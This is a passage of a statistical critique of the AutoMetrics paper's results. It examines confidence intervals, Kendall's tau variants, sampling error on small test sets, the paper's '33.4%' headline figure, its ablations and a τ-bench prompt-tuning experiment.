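| EvalGen | 0.474 ± 0.03 | 0.382 ± 0.05 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.145 ± 0.00 |
| CoGym | 0.329 ± 0.02 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

The two intervals don't overlap on HelpSteer2, EvalGen or SimpEval, though the gap on SimpEval is very small. Gaps like these would be rare if the intervals covered the choice of outputs. Some of the fall on HelpSteer2 and EvalGen may come from choosing the settings on the development data, but the correlation rose on SimpEval and CoGym. The test runs on EvalGen and CoGym may also have used only the generated judges, because both training sets are below the threshold of 80. In that case the EvalGen gap would be larger, since the generated judges alone had a tau of 0.503 ± 0.03 on the development data.

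Anyone reproducing the intervals should check the toolkit's settings first. According to an early release's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the toolkit stores metric scores on disk by default and reuses them when the text and settings are the same. A second run that reused stored scores would look perfectly stable. The published runs can't have reused stored scores for everything, because the widths of the judges' intervals are far from zero.

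### Sampling error on EvalGen and CoGym

The main text gives training sizes for the two smallest datasets, 57 examples for EvalGen and 37 for CoGym, but no test sizes. That leaves at most 43 examples of EvalGen and 35 of CoGym for testing. The real numbers must be lower, because the development data also came out of the remainder. The Fisher-type formula gives these approximate 95% intervals for AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B:

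| Dataset | Published | Largest possible test set | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalGen | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.54 (43 outputs) | 0.10 to 0.61 (22 outputs) |
| CoGym | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.55 (35 outputs) | 0.04 to 0.62 (18 outputs) |

Under the most favourable assumption, the interval for EvalGen is three and a half times as wide as the published one. If the figures are tau-b, thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels would widen it by roughly another fifth.

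Pairing would narrow the interval for the 0.110 gap between AutoMetrics and the judge, but only the individual scores can show by how much. Adding the run noise to the sampling error on 43 outputs gives:

| Correlation between the sampling errors | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

These intervals are slightly too wide, because some of the judge's run noise is already part of its sampling error. But correcting for this overlap would not support the claim, since Welch's interval includes zero even when sampling error is left out.

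### Which tau, and what it hides on EvalGen

The table's caption labels the figures "Kendall's Tau", and the main text doesn't specify which version. If the researchers used SciPy's default, the figures are tau-b, which affects the comparison between AutoMetrics and the judge on yes-or-no labels.

AutoMetrics' final score is a weighted sum with few ties, so its tau-b against binary labels is capped at about 0.72 for 43 EvalGen outputs split as evenly as possible. The judge answers 1 or 0, so its tau-b can reach 1. Dividing AutoMetrics' 0.382 by 0.72 gives 0.53, which corresponds to a 77% chance of scoring a random thumbs-up output above a random thumbs-down one. For a judge that gives as many 1s as the users do, a tau-b of 0.272 corresponds to a 64% chance, counting ties as half right.

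So the published gap may understate AutoMetrics' advantage on EvalGen. If the labels were unbalanced, the cap on AutoMetrics' correlation would be even lower, but the conversion for the judge would also change. The area under the ROC curve would have put both methods on the same scale.

### The 0.007 gap on RealHumanEval

RealHumanEval is the only dataset where AutoMetrics passes all three rules against the highest baseline with Qwen3-32B. Its correlation is 0.145, compared with 0.138 for the baseline. Without ties, this gap of 0.007 means that AutoMetrics orders one more pair correctly in about every 290.

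The gap passes because both half-widths round to 0.00, but sampling error is larger than that. If all 5,204 code suggestions had been test data, each tau would have an interval of about ±0.02 for binary labels, three times the gap. Even then, the gap would be significant in a paired comparison only if the sampling errors of the two taus correlated at about 0.95 or more, and the actual test set must be smaller. The result is reasonable evidence that AutoMetrics is about as good as the best existing metric here, but not that it is better.

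The comparison with the other baselines is also less clear than it looks. DnA Eval's tau with Qwen3-32B was 0.071 ± 0.15, so its interval extends to 0.22, well above AutoMetrics' tau. With GPT-4o-mini, DnA Eval's tau was 0.152 ± 0.01, just below AutoMetrics' 0.160.

### The −0.034 on CoGym

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest tau on CoGym, 0.365. With GPT-4o-mini, its tau is −0.034, below every baseline except MetaMetrics. The two results use the same method, dataset and number of runs, and differ only in the language model that writes and runs the judges.

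A half-width of 0.17 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 between runs, so some runs probably had a positive tau and others a negative one. With 35 test outputs, the sampling interval around the average is −0.26 to 0.20. The individual judges that GPT-4o-mini wrote for this task did much better on the validation data, where the average tau for each way of generating them was between 0.29 and 0.51. The researchers trained on 37 examples, and they attribute weak results with fewer than 80 mostly to regression being unstable on so little data. That instability could explain the drop in tau from validation to test, as could an easier validation set.

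The main result on CoGym has the same weakness. With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics leads DnA Eval by 0.012, but the half-width of DnA Eval's interval is 0.25. Neither this win nor the loss with the other model is firm evidence of how AutoMetrics would do on new travel plans, which is a reason to test any metric it produces from a few dozen ratings against new ratings.

### The 33.4% headline

The abstract reports an improvement in Kendall correlation of "up to 33.4%" over LLM judges, and the table caption attributes it to EvalGen. But the EvalGen correlations in the table are 0.382 for AutoMetrics and 0.272 for the judge, an improvement of 40%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the unrounded ratio must lie between 1.40 and 1.41. No other comparison between AutoMetrics and a judge in the table gives 33.4%. The nearest is CoGym with Qwen3-32B, at 32%.

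Ryan and colleagues kept the figure in the abstract of the 2026 conference paper, and it also appears on the released toolkit's PyPI page, *Automatically generate evaluators that approximate human judgements*. It may be left over from an earlier set of results, or it may be a copying error, since AutoMetrics' tau on EvalGen with GPT-4o-mini is 0.334.

The mistake understates the improvement, but percentages are a poor way to compare taus anyway. On RealHumanEval with Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics' tau is 480% higher than the judge's, because the judge's is only 0.025. Counting only variation between runs, the interval for the gap on EvalGen goes from 7% below the judge's tau to 88% above it. The two taus and the interval for their difference are more informative.

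### What the paper does well

Ryan and colleagues did all their tuning on development data and write that they never based a design decision on the test sets. On EvalGen, tau fell from 0.474 on the development data to 0.382 on the test set, so reporting the development result would have overstated the metric's agreement with human judgements. Ryan and colleagues also report unfavourable results, such as the CoGym figure.

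The AutoMetrics ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, support combining several metrics, though not on every dataset. On EvalGen's development data, the single best metric had a correlation of 0.353 ± 0.23, while five combined had 0.474 ± 0.03. The combination also varied far less between runs, which is an advantage for anyone who has to build a metric once and rely on it. On HelpSteer2, a single metric had 0.393 and five had 0.387.

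Other ablations include differences too small to interpret. The researchers conclude that metric cards help the search on all five datasets, but on SimpEval tau is 0.286 ± 0.02 with the cards and 0.281 ± 0.04 without them, and on CoGym it is 0.302 ± 0.06 with them and 0.292 ± 0.06 without. The gains are clearest on HelpSteer2 (0.378 against 0.328) and EvalGen (0.522 against 0.427).

AutoMetrics was also trained on different amounts of data, from 5 examples to 640 on the two largest datasets. Performance levelled off at around 80 examples. This helps in deciding how many ratings to collect for training, but a test set needs its own ratings, and a test set of 80 would be small.

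Criterion validity is only part of their evaluation. Their test of construct validity, which compares damaged and harmlessly changed outputs with the originals, produces two figures. With s for a metric's normalised score, they are:

sensitivity = share of outputs with s(damaged) < s(original)

stability = 1 − average of |s(original) − s(harmlessly changed)|

Both measures are necessary, because a metric that gave every output the same score would have a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. AutoMetrics scored damaged outputs lower in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. It also beat a random baseline on stability. A colleague from outside the project rated 150 SimpEval sentence pairs without using any metric. Those ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80, so most of the damaged outputs really were worse, and most of the changes meant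 to be harmless were close to harmless.

The last experiment used AutoMetrics to improve an airline customer-service agent from τ-bench, a test with simulated customers. The researchers tuned the agent's prompt automatically, using either the true success signal or a metric from AutoMetrics as the target.

| Version | Success on 25 test tasks, five trials |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.60 |
| Tuned on the true signal | 0.680 ± 0.11 |
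| Tuned on AutoMetrics | 0.720 ± 0.06 |

The researchers report the gain over the untuned agent as significant (p < 0.05). However, 0.72 is 18 of 25 tasks and 0.60 is 15, and all five trials used the same 25 tasks. Treating the tasks as a sample gives an interval of about ±0.18 around 0.72. The experiment makes it plausible that such a metric can guide tuning, and the similar result for the true signal is consistent with this. But AutoMetrics had learned from the true signal on the 25 training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with noisier human ratings.

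### The EvalGen row, rewritten

The published entry is "0.382 ± 0.05" beside "0.272 ± 0.13". A fuller version would start with a description of the test: product descriptions with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, at most 43 test outputs, judges running on Qwen3-32B, and five runs that each used a new seed on the same test outputs. The figures would then be:

| EvalGen, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics | LLM judge | Gap |
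|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau over five runs | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.110 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.04 | 0.10 | |
| 95% interval, runs only | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.40 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| 95% interval, runs and test data | 0.19 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.47 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

The last row is approximate, and its interval for the gap assumes that the two sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8. The researchers could use the individual scores to replace this approximation with a paired bootstrap that resamples outputs and runs together. They could also report the exact number of test outputs, the share with a thumbs-up, the version of tau and the five separate taus for each method.

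The sentence that goes with the row would also change, to say that AutoMetrics had a higher average tau than the judge on these descriptions and varied less between runs, but that we can't tell from these data which would agree better with users on new ones. Even with run noise averaged away, a study would need about 95 test outputs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.11 if the sampling errors correlate at 0.8, and about 230 if they correlate at 0.5. The whole EvalGen dataset has 100 outputs.
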